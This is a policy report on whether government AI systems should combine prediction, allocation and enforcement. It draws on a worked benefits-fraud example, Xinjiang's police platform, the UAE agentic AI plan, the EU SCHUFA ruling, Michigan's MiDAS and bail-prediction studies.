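# Should AI Systems That Predict Also Allocate and Enforce? Combining Administrative Roles in Automated Government

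## The four roles and how one system comes to hold them

Automated government is the use of software to do administrative work that officials once did by hand, such as checking records, assessing risks, granting claims and recovering money. For decades the software mostly stored files and applied rules that officials had written. Machine learning, a form of artificial intelligence (AI) that finds statistical patterns in past cases, now lets an agency estimate things it does not yet know about a person. AI agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks with little supervision, can then act on the estimate without waiting for an official. An agency with both has to settle whether the system that makes a forecast should also make the decision and carry it out.

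The four roles are sensing, prediction, allocation and enforcement. Sensing is collecting and linking data about people, places or transactions, as a welfare agency does when it matches its list of claimants against employers' payroll records. Prediction is estimating the probability of something not yet known, whether past, present or future. A tax office predicts when it estimates a 30% chance that a filed return left out income. Allocation is deciding who receives a benefit, a service, an inspection or another scarce resource, as a housing department does when it ranks the people on its waiting list. Enforcement is imposing a consequence on someone, such as a stopped payment, a debt, a fine or detention. A city enforces when it fines a car's owner for driving in a bus lane.

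The boundaries between the roles are not always clear. Refusing a new claim counts as allocation and stopping an existing payment counts as enforcement, though both may leave a household equally short of money. Inspections have features of both roles, because an office has a limited number to assign and each one burdens the person inspected.

*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares thirty government uses of AI and sorts them by purpose rather than by role. Control-oriented systems detect violations, monitor behaviour, impose sanctions or restrict access to services; support-oriented systems widen access, reduce paperwork or inform decisions that carry no direct sanction. Federal agencies leaned towards control and cities towards service, with the states in between. This classification is useful for understanding what governments want from AI, but Dedyaev classified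 systems that did both jobs only by the function with the most direct consequences for the people affected. Those mixed systems are the subject of this report, and describing them by their roles shows both functions.

### Three kinds of combination

An agency can bring the roles together in three ways, which differ mainly in where a person could step in.

A single model might read the records, judge the claim and send an order to the payment system. It does not have to output an estimate along the way, so an auditor may find nothing to examine between the input data and the order.

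Several linked programs under one operator can also combine the roles. One program gathers records, another scores them, and a third acts on any score above a set level. Because the programs are separate, an auditor can log what passes between them, and the operator can cut a link or assign an official to oversee it. But the operator controls the whole chain, so it decides whether any of this happens.

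An agency can also hold all four powers but use separate tools for them. Its staff read a risk score on one screen, decide what to do, and type an instruction into another. The tools remain separate because nothing happens until a person carries a result from one to the next. In this report, "combined system" means a single model or a linked set of programs that holds two or more of the roles. An agency with separate tools does not have a combined system, although it would take only a modest software project to create one.

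### A benefits office

An imaginary benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. It buys a model that catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Most people who hear "catches 90%" expect most flags to be right. In fact 1,800 of the 6,700 flags are right, or about 27%. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent. In the notation of probability, where P(fraud | flag) means the chance of fraud given a flag:

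P(fraud | flag) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

Accuracy alone is misleading here. The model classifies 94.9% of all claims correctly, but a useless model that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

At first the office uses the model only to rank files for its investigators. Investigators find fraud in 2 of every 100 files they open at random, and in 27 of every 100 the model flags. The model now predicts and also does a small part of the allocation, because its ranking determines where investigators spend their time. An honest claimant whose file is flagged gets a letter or an interview, and perhaps some delay, before an investigator clears the file.

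Next the office connects the model to the payment system, so that a flag stops the money. The model's accuracy doesn't change. The 1,800 frauds end sooner, but 4,900 honest households lose income before anyone has read their files. Finding the mistake is now the claimant's job instead of a paid investigator's, and the claimant has to notice the problem, work out what happened and object. If half of these households never object, 2,450 lose a benefit they had a right to. The office also learns less about the model's errors. Its investigators used to discover which flags were wrong, but now a wrongly flagged claimant who gives up looks much like a caught fraudster in the records.

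Finally, the office lets the system collect debts. The software treats a flag as evidence that earlier payments were also wrong, calculates a debt and deducts it from wages or tax refunds. An honest claimant who would previously have lost only this month's payment now also owes money for past years. The error is also harder to reverse, because someone has to refund the deductions, and perhaps interest, as well as restart the payment.

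The 27% accuracy figure stays the same throughout, and the model still misses 200 frauds. But each of the 4,900 errors does more harm, and a larger share of the work of correcting them falls on the people harmed. The office therefore cannot decide where to stop from the accuracy figure alone. An office would understandably keep going, because checking 6,700 files takes many staff hours, each new connection removes a delay, and nobody ever has to propose giving all the powers to one machine.

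### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, combined nearly all four roles in one system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplied it. The main public account is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app officials use to communicate with the platform, and Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered it. Cure53's researchers never logged in or connected to the platform's servers, so the evidence shows in detail what the app required officials to do, but much less about what happened inside the central system.

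The sensing was very broad. Procurement documents describe feeds from cameras, some with facial recognition, from devices that pick up the identifying addresses of phones and computers, and from checkpoints and the visitor systems of housing compounds and schools. The app shows that the platform also drew on data from electricity use and from petrol stations, where drivers had to swipe an identity card before filling up. Officials entered other information by hand, much of it during home visits, including height, blood type, car colour, and religious and political status. The platform linked all of this to the person's national identity number.

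The platform then flagged behaviour that its designers considered abnormal, most of it legal in China. Human Rights Watch found alerts for people who used an "unusual" amount of electricity, who had stayed abroad "too long", whose phone had dropped off the network, or who bought petrol for a car registered to somebody else. A relative's new phone number could also trigger an alert. The app listed 36 types of person for special attention and marked 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

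An officer received a flag as an "investigative mission". For the electricity alert, the officer visited, chose an explanation from a drop-down menu (new appliances, renovation, "farmer", no explanation) and recorded whether the police should look further. At checkpoints, officers had less to consider. The app's source code points to three instructions for a person the system had matched: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately. One man described an orange alarm going off as he entered a shopping mall, a week after the police had released him from detention. Officers advised him to stay away from public places and explained that the list changed every day.

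Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) shows more clearly what could follow. It analyzes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, apparently all flagged by the platform. Officials evaluated them and sent them to "political education" camps. One entry, for a woman the researchers call Ms. T, gives "links to sensitive countries" as the reason for her detention and records four calls from a foreign number, down to the second. The researchers called the number and reached her sister. The list cites terrorism or extremism for only about a tenth of the detainees and records no alleged act of violence by any of them. China's constitution requires prosecutors or courts to approve arrests. As far as Human Rights Watch could establish, neither took part; police and other administrative officials decided alone.

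Officials did, then, have a say in whether a flagged person was detained. One who had worked with the platform told the organisation that at first, if he and his colleagues marked a person as suspicious, the village committee and the police took that person away. Arrest quotas followed, and they began detaining people more or less at random, including drunks and people who quarrelled with neighbours. Later, worn out by the volume of checks, they put leading questions to villagers and ticked the harmless answer. They had first detained too many people and then cleared people without properly checking them, and neither failure had much to do with whether the flags were right. The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, so the people who might have checked the system were working under its supervision.

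Officials later used the platform's data, which had been gathered to find suspects, for allocation too. Government reports from 2018 and 2019, cited by Human Rights Watch, describe officials using it to screen applicants for police jobs and for poverty relief, and to choose "politically reliable" people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to work in factories elsewhere in China.

Nothing in either investigation suggests that the predictions in Xinjiang were accurate, so the case is poor evidence about what accurate prediction would justify. Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the vehicle's registered owner. It is not known how far the central system used anything more advanced. The case does show that one system can combine the roles using only linked databases, if-then rules and drop-down menus, if its operator has unchecked power over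 every step.

### The plan in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), by contrast, is starting with capable software and a programme concerned mainly with public services. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. The stated purpose, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, was "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed described models that would monitor and analyse changes, make recommendations, manage operations, "run an independent series of actions without human intervention" and evaluate the results. That list runs from sensing to acting on decisions, but does not include penalties. The same Cabinet meeting approved a data-sharing policy under which government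 bodies collect each piece of data once and share it. Ministers and directors general would be judged partly on how fast they adopted the new system.

By late 2026 the government had deployed much less than this. In mid-May the project team was still identifying the requirements and mechanisms for reaching 50%, according to protocol.dubai.ae's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). A week later the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them as mostly helping staff. The procurement agent supports purchasing teams, and the customer-service agent finds information for the employees who answer the public. The tax agent comes closest to enforcement, but its announced job is to improve data checks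 and the review of returns, with no mention of a power to issue tax bills or penalties.

More agents may be running by now. Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) mentions 90-day sprints, announced in June, in which 50 federal entities were to develop their own agents, so the four from May are a minimum. But the project's central parts are recent or still to come. The Cabinet approved a strategy for the project only on 25 November, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents (Gulf News, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026). Mira, an assistant through which residents will reach government services, is due in March 2027. Two days after the Cabinet meeting, the government named the first 17 technology partners for FedAI, and Gokulan (2026),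 in *UAE's next AI leap*, still described the 50% as a plan.

The wording of the target has also changed. In April the goal was autonomous decision-making, while the November strategy's target is "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. A service in which an agent drafts and an official decides would meet the November target but not the April one. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the company Reem Finance, made a similar point after the April announcement. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, he called 50% achievable if it counts AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones, but expected problems of trust and accountability to hold back full autonomy in complex decisions. The government could therefore reach 50% without combining the roles very far. Still, the April announcement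 leaves little doubt that someone wants to combine them, and a shared platform with shared data would make them easy to link later.

### The argument in four premises

Officials who favour such systems tend to offer parts of a justification. Chinese authorities have claimed that their "predictive" technologies keep Xinjiang safe by targeting criminals "with precision". At the retreat where the UAE launched its first agents, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said the technology would bring a landmark shift in the speed and quality of decisions, according to protocol.dubai.ae's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026). Neither claim amounts to a full case for giving one system all the roles. A full case would have to run something like this:

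1. The system predicts better than officials do.
2. Better prediction makes better decisions.
3. Whoever decides better should decide.
4. Whoever should decide should also enforce.

Premise 1 can be tested by measurement, and the benefits office example can easily be set up to satisfy it. Suppose experienced staff, reading the same 100,000 files, would catch 60% of the frauds and wrongly suspect 10% of the honest claimants. They would flag 1,200 frauds and 9,800 honest people, so about 11% of their suspicions would be right. The model does better on both counts. Real agencies may find a smaller difference, or may never have made the comparison, but assuming that the model is better gives the rest of the argument a fair test.

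Premise 2 adds a judgment about how bad it is to cut off an honest household compared with paying a dishonest one, which no fraud estimate contains. Two offices with the same model and the same 6,700 flags could disagree about that and stop very different numbers of payments. Premise 3 moves from who gets better results to who has the standing to make a decision that other people must accept, which measuring results cannot settle alone. Premise 4 adds the power to enforce the decision, which many administrations have deliberately kept separate from the power to make it.

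Someone who accepts all four premises should want the office to connect its model to payments and debt collection and leave it running. But a person could accept the first, doubt the second, and still support letting the model rank files for investigators, since that use depends only on the claim that a pile with 27% fraud is a better place to look than one with 2%. Letting the system stop payments on its own depends on premises 2 and 3, and also on premise 4, because a stopped payment is already a consequence.

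## When a prediction is already a decision

Whether an agency has handed over decisions to a predictive model depends on what its officials do after the model flags a case and before the payment is stopped. Agencies often say that they have not handed over any decisions, because an official still signs each one.

A score is a number, such as a 40% chance that a claim is fraudulent. A recommendation attaches an action to the number, such as "suspend every claim above 25%", and somebody has to choose the 25% threshold. A decision changes the claimant's position, so that she loses the money unless she objects and wins. Execution is the payment system withholding the money. An agency can formally assign each of these four steps to a different person or program, but in practice the score can determine the other three, even though a person signs the decision.

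Time is one reason. The imaginary benefits office has 6,700 flagged files a year. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes about 2,200 hours, more than one full-time job. Two minutes each would reduce that to about 220 hours, but that is barely enough time to read the score and the claimant's name. Another reason is that an official who sees only the records the model has already used will rarely find grounds to disagree with it. Officials also have to consider blame. In *The Chancellor Trap*, a study of how AI changes who governs, Niu (2026) points out that officials who override a system and turn out to be wrong carry the responsibility alone, while those who follow it can blame the system.

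An auditor might try to detect this by counting how often officials agree with the model, but would also need to know how often the model is right. If 95% of flags are right, an official who confirms 95% of them may be doing the job well. In the benefits office, only 27% are right. An official there who confirmed 95% of flags would stop 6,365 payments, at least 4,565 of them to honest households.

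Even a careful reviewer sees only the cases that the system sends. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, uses the term "oversight fallacy" for the belief that a person who checks outputs is in control, when designers have already chosen the goals, data and trade-offs. The article is an opinion piece and its main example is a made-up city, but the point holds for the benefits office. Whoever set the cut-off decided roughly how many honest people would come under suspicion, and a reviewer checking individual files cannot change that.

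### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on whether a score could itself be a decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is better known as SCHUFA, after a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA places a person in a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate how likely that person is to repay a loan.

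A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

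Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

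The court considered three conditions. First, there has to be a decision, a word the judges read broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision has to rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed this for the score, which SCHUFA's software produced. Third, the decision has to affect the person significantly. Here the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank receiving too low a score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". Since the bank "draws strongly" on the score, calculating it already counts as an automated decision.

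On the second condition, SCHUFA had pointed to the people at the bank, but the judges asked whether a person had taken part in making the score, so a bank employee's later signature didn't help. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how the score was made. Two organisations could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work.

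The court treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, observes. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders used it as one consideration among several and often lent to people with low scores. The court also didn't define "almost all" as a percentage, so an agency whose staff follow a model in 80% of cases cannot tell from the judgment whether the model's predictions count as decisions.

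Public bodies can also use an exception for automated decisions authorised by law, and the GDPR's preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion. The authorising law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. An EU country could therefore let a benefits office stop payments automatically if it passed such a law and met the GDPR's other requirements. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany had such a law for credit scores, because German law regulated the use of a score and not its calculation.

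Accuracy has almost no bearing on whether Article 22 applies, because the judges looked at how the score affects people. The law requires operators to keep errors low, but a very accurate score is as much an automated decision as a bad one if a lender draws strongly on it.

### What the person can find out

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how it was made. The CJEU considered this problem in February 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, the customer's credit score was in fact good.

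According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company in this position must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since few people could understand it. The company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result, for example that the operator would have accepted her with one more year at the same address. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

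This helps a person whose file contains an error. It helps less when the file is accurate but the model's prediction about her is wrong, as it is for many of the 4,900 honest households. She can learn that a recent move and an irregular income raised her score, but both facts may be true, which leaves her no error to correct.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. Member states pulled back from the proposal, and *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council of the European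 Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, keeps the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble loosens the contract exception. A company could automate a decision "necessary" for a contract even if a human could also have made it. This change would matter more to lenders and phone companies than to welfare offices, which usually depend on authorisation by law.

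None of this is in force, so the version of Article 22 that the CJEU interpreted in SCHUFA still applies. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament has settled its own. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the package from the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

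### Do officials defer?

SCHUFA makes a legal question depend on how people respond to automated advice. Psychologists began testing this with piloting tasks. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) put students in a simulated cockpit, some with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid and others with only the instruments. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions even though the instruments in front of them were correct. Researchers call this automation bias, and it has since shaped much of the debate about human review.

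Results from public administration are more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants received a prediction and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whichever source it came from. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud detection in childcare benefits, which the researchers suspect had made them wary.

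*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found another kind of selectivity in an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations made no clear difference. Reviewers like these do not approve every recommendation, but they are least likely to catch the errors they share with the model, which are the ones for which an agency most needs a second opinion.

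*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a larger and more recent experiment. In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with AI advice. Some received advice from a discriminatory system and others from one built to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. They worked in the private sector and the choices were experimental, but they were experienced people doing a familiar kind of work.

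The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared those scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

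The apparent conflict between these studies is partly about definitions, because they measure different things. The Dutch experiments tested whether people defer more to a machine than to an expert, so a finding of "no automation bias" is compatible with a great deal of deference to both. For someone who loses a benefit, it matters more whether the reviewer would have caught the mistake, and a reviewer who trusts every adviser equally might not. The Allegheny result suggests that review works better when the reviewer has information the model lacks, and a benefits official with two minutes and a risk score has no such advantage.

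### Michigan's unemployment system

Michigan removed the reviewer entirely. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) describes how the system worked, based on the account of former claimants who sued.

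MiDAS compared claims with the wages that employers reported. When it found a discrepancy, it opened a case. One source of false discrepancies was averaging. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven. Spread over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she seems to have been working while she claimed. (Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a similar way.)

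The software then sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she did not answer within ten days, or chose an answer the software treated as an admission, MiDAS found that she had committed fraud. It sent the notice, ended any remaining benefits and demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the sum. If she missed the deadline for an appeal, the state could take the money from her wages and tax refunds. Because silence counted against her and no official had to review the case between the discrepancy and the fraud finding, the score, the decision and much of the enforcement had become one process.

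*SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake), citing Proof News, reports that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 fraud findings, it found that 93% did not involve fraud. A fuller review, reported in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, IEEE Spectrum, 2018), found that 85% of 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had some part.

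Cases that involved staff had about half the error rate of those that didn't. This difference may overstate what the staff contributed, because nobody assigned cases to them at random and they may have received clearer ones. Adding staff improved a process built on bad inferences, but a 44% error rate is still unacceptable for accusations of fraud.

Redress was slow. The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and had refunded about $21 million by 2017, the year it settled a federal lawsuit over the system. A class action for the harm people had suffered, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In October 2022, after some claimants had waited nine years, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

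MiDAS is weak evidence against systems that predict accurately, because its own predictions were very poor. But it shows how long a combined system can repeat the same mistake. An investigator who opened a hundred of these files would probably have noticed that most contained no fraud.

### Food aid and the cost of reviewers

Michigan now uses AI on another benefit, and this time officials say that people make the decisions. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors before staff approve a case. Blake reports that it did 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per review. A spokesperson said that the eligibility specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". The state has not disclosed how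 often MiCARA flags a correct case, so outsiders cannot judge how much work that specialist has to do.

Other states are buying similar tools. Nevada spent about $1 million on software that scores likely errors by risk so that staff can start with the worst cases. The supplier, SAS, says it helped find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. At that rate, it would pay for itself in about eight months. The state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects it to be fully operational in early 2027. Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce errors.

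The states have a strong financial reason to do this. Under a new federal law, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional, but not wrongful denials of eligible people, which go into a separate measure. A state could therefore lower its payment error rate by demanding more proof from everyone, while some eligible families give up. A specialist who makes every final decision still works under that incentive, and so does whoever sets the threshold for flagging a case.

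Agencies also need enough staff to keep a promise that a human will decide. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP at the federal level, told a conference that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back.

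Rojas was talking about agents on the department's computer networks, and nothing in the report suggests that he had food-aid decisions in mind. He also said that agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where the agency has analysed its networks, isolated the sensitive parts and kept up continuous monitoring. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans involved. Still, Rojas's reason would apply equally to a benefits office. Reviewers cost money every year, and when a budget shrinks, an agency can keep requiring their signatures but cut the time they spend on each file, without changing any rules.

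### The chancellor trap

If reviewers stop reviewing, the people in charge may not find out. Niu calls this the chancellor trap, in which power moves from those who formally decide to whatever prepares the decision for them, and failures become harder for those in charge to see.

The name comes from imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. He and his successors could not read everything that arrived, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply, which he did in red ink. He generally approved the secretaries' drafts, because rejecting one meant working out the answer again. Niu argues that AI systems which select documents, rank cases and draft decisions put modern officials in the same position. An error can then pass through the whole process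 without anyone at the top recognising it.

That account of how a signature loses its meaning is plausible, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits it. The tax authority's software labelled some parents as high risk, using dual nationality as one of its indicators. Case officers could in theory review the files, but in Niu's account the label created a presumption of guilt that they could not overcome. We can't tell from such cases how common the problem is, though, because we know only about the failures that became public.

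Niu therefore also studied ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024. The study compared each country's score on a United Nations index of online public services with whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, recorded any incident there the following year. A rise of 0.1 in a country's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in its chance of having any recorded incident. When a country did have incidents, the index did not predict how many.

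This support is thin because there are only 80 observations and the main estimate misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The estimate from a second model meets the threshold, but that model uses only six countries because the other four had incidents in every year or in none. The database also includes failures by private companies, so a self-driving car crash counts as much as a wrongly stopped benefit. Above all, a country with better digital services might record fewer failures because fewer occur there. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule this out and presents the analysis as a plausibility check.

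An agency could test whether its failures are reaching its managers by having staff re-examine a random sample of closed cases, including those nobody contested, and comparing the errors they find with the ones managers had learned of through complaints and appeals. A large difference would mean that the agency was keeping failures from its managers, whether or not anyone intended it. Michigan's review came close to such a test. Until then, the state agency's records had listed tens of thousands of its mistakes as fraud it had caught.

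## Whether accurate prediction makes good allocation

Michigan's fraud software predicted badly, so its failure doesn't test premise 1, that a system can predict better than officials, or premise 2, that better prediction makes better decisions. A fair test needs a good model and a decision that depends almost entirely on a forecast. New York City's bail courts come close to providing such a test.

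### The bail study

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to base this decision only on whether the defendant was likely to miss a court date. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* because the law made the decision depend on a prediction alone.

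They obtained records of 758,027 defendants who had faced this decision between 2008 and 2013. They used part of the data to train gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together the results of many small flow charts of yes-or-no questions, each built to correct the errors of those before it. The model used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including any missed court dates, to estimate the probability that the defendant would miss court if released.

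The model was only moderately accurate. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who didn't, it gave the first a higher risk score about 71% of the time, while guessing would do so 50% of the time. This figure, called the AUC, appears in most of the studies below. But the judges had made some very bad decisions. Among the riskiest 1% of defendants, to whom the model gave a 63% chance of missing court, judges released almost half, and 56% of those released did miss court.

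Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man because of something in the courtroom that isn't in his file. Judging him by released defendants with similar files would then make him look safer than he was. Kleinberg and colleagues handled this problem in two ways.

The researchers first compared strict judges with lenient ones. Which judge hears a case depends on who is working that day, so both kinds see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83% of defendants. The next fifth jailed about 7 more in every 100. If they had followed the model's ranking, all of these extra defendants would have come from the riskiest 12%, but only a third did. The extra jailing cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Following the model's ranking would have cut them by the same amount while jailing fewer than 3 more in every 100. This comparison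 doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done, because the lenient judges had released similar defendants and the court had recorded what those defendants did.

They then simulated using the model for every decision, which meant releasing some people whom judges had jailed. They assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the model could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by 41.9% with no more missed dates. The paper calls the first figure a reduction in crime, but in the New York data "crime" means missing court. As a check, they made the worst possible assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The gains were smaller but still large, at about 14% and 19%.

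The judges' problem seems to have been that they were inconsistent. A second model, trained only to imitate their decisions, did better than they did. Judges mostly made worse decisions when something, such as the defendant's appearance or their own mood, led them to depart from their usual pattern.

This is strong evidence for premise 1, and for premise 2 in the case of bail. But the researchers warned against extending this evidence to sentencing. Sentencing also has to account for deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a model that predicts reoffending better than a judge does not necessarily produce better sentences. They also left the choice between more jailing and more missed court dates to society, and expected courts to use such models as aids.

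### What happened with other judges and other tools

The simulation pooled all the judges and assumed that they weighed errors alike. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, also studied New York's courts but analysed each judge separately, allowing judges to differ in how much they disliked jailing people and in what they noticed in court. Even so, at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes that such differences could not explain.

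The mistakes were concentrated among the defendants with the highest and lowest risks. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan estimated that automating only those decisions would do at least as well as the judges and up to 20% better, on a measure that combined missed court dates with jailing. Replacing the judges completely had mixed results and could do up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight the measure gave to each harm. So a model that can correct many of an official's mistakes may not be the better choice for deciding all of the official's cases.

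Some judges can also improve on an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. At the same release rate, overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to information the algorithm lacked, such as mental health and money troubles, and the worse ones reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race.

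The least favourable result for algorithms comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that gave judges a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found in the trial's interim data that the assessments did not improve the judges' decisions. Following the tool alone would have led to more mistakes than the judges made, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

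The tools probably explain much of the difference from New York. Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment, a short formula based on age and criminal history that many American courts share. The New York model was far more flexible and was trained on the city's own cases. Reviewing this research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found only one court or parole system that used advanced machine learning, so the disappointing results come mainly from older formulas. An agency that wants to rely on premise 1 has to test its own model against its own staff's decisions.

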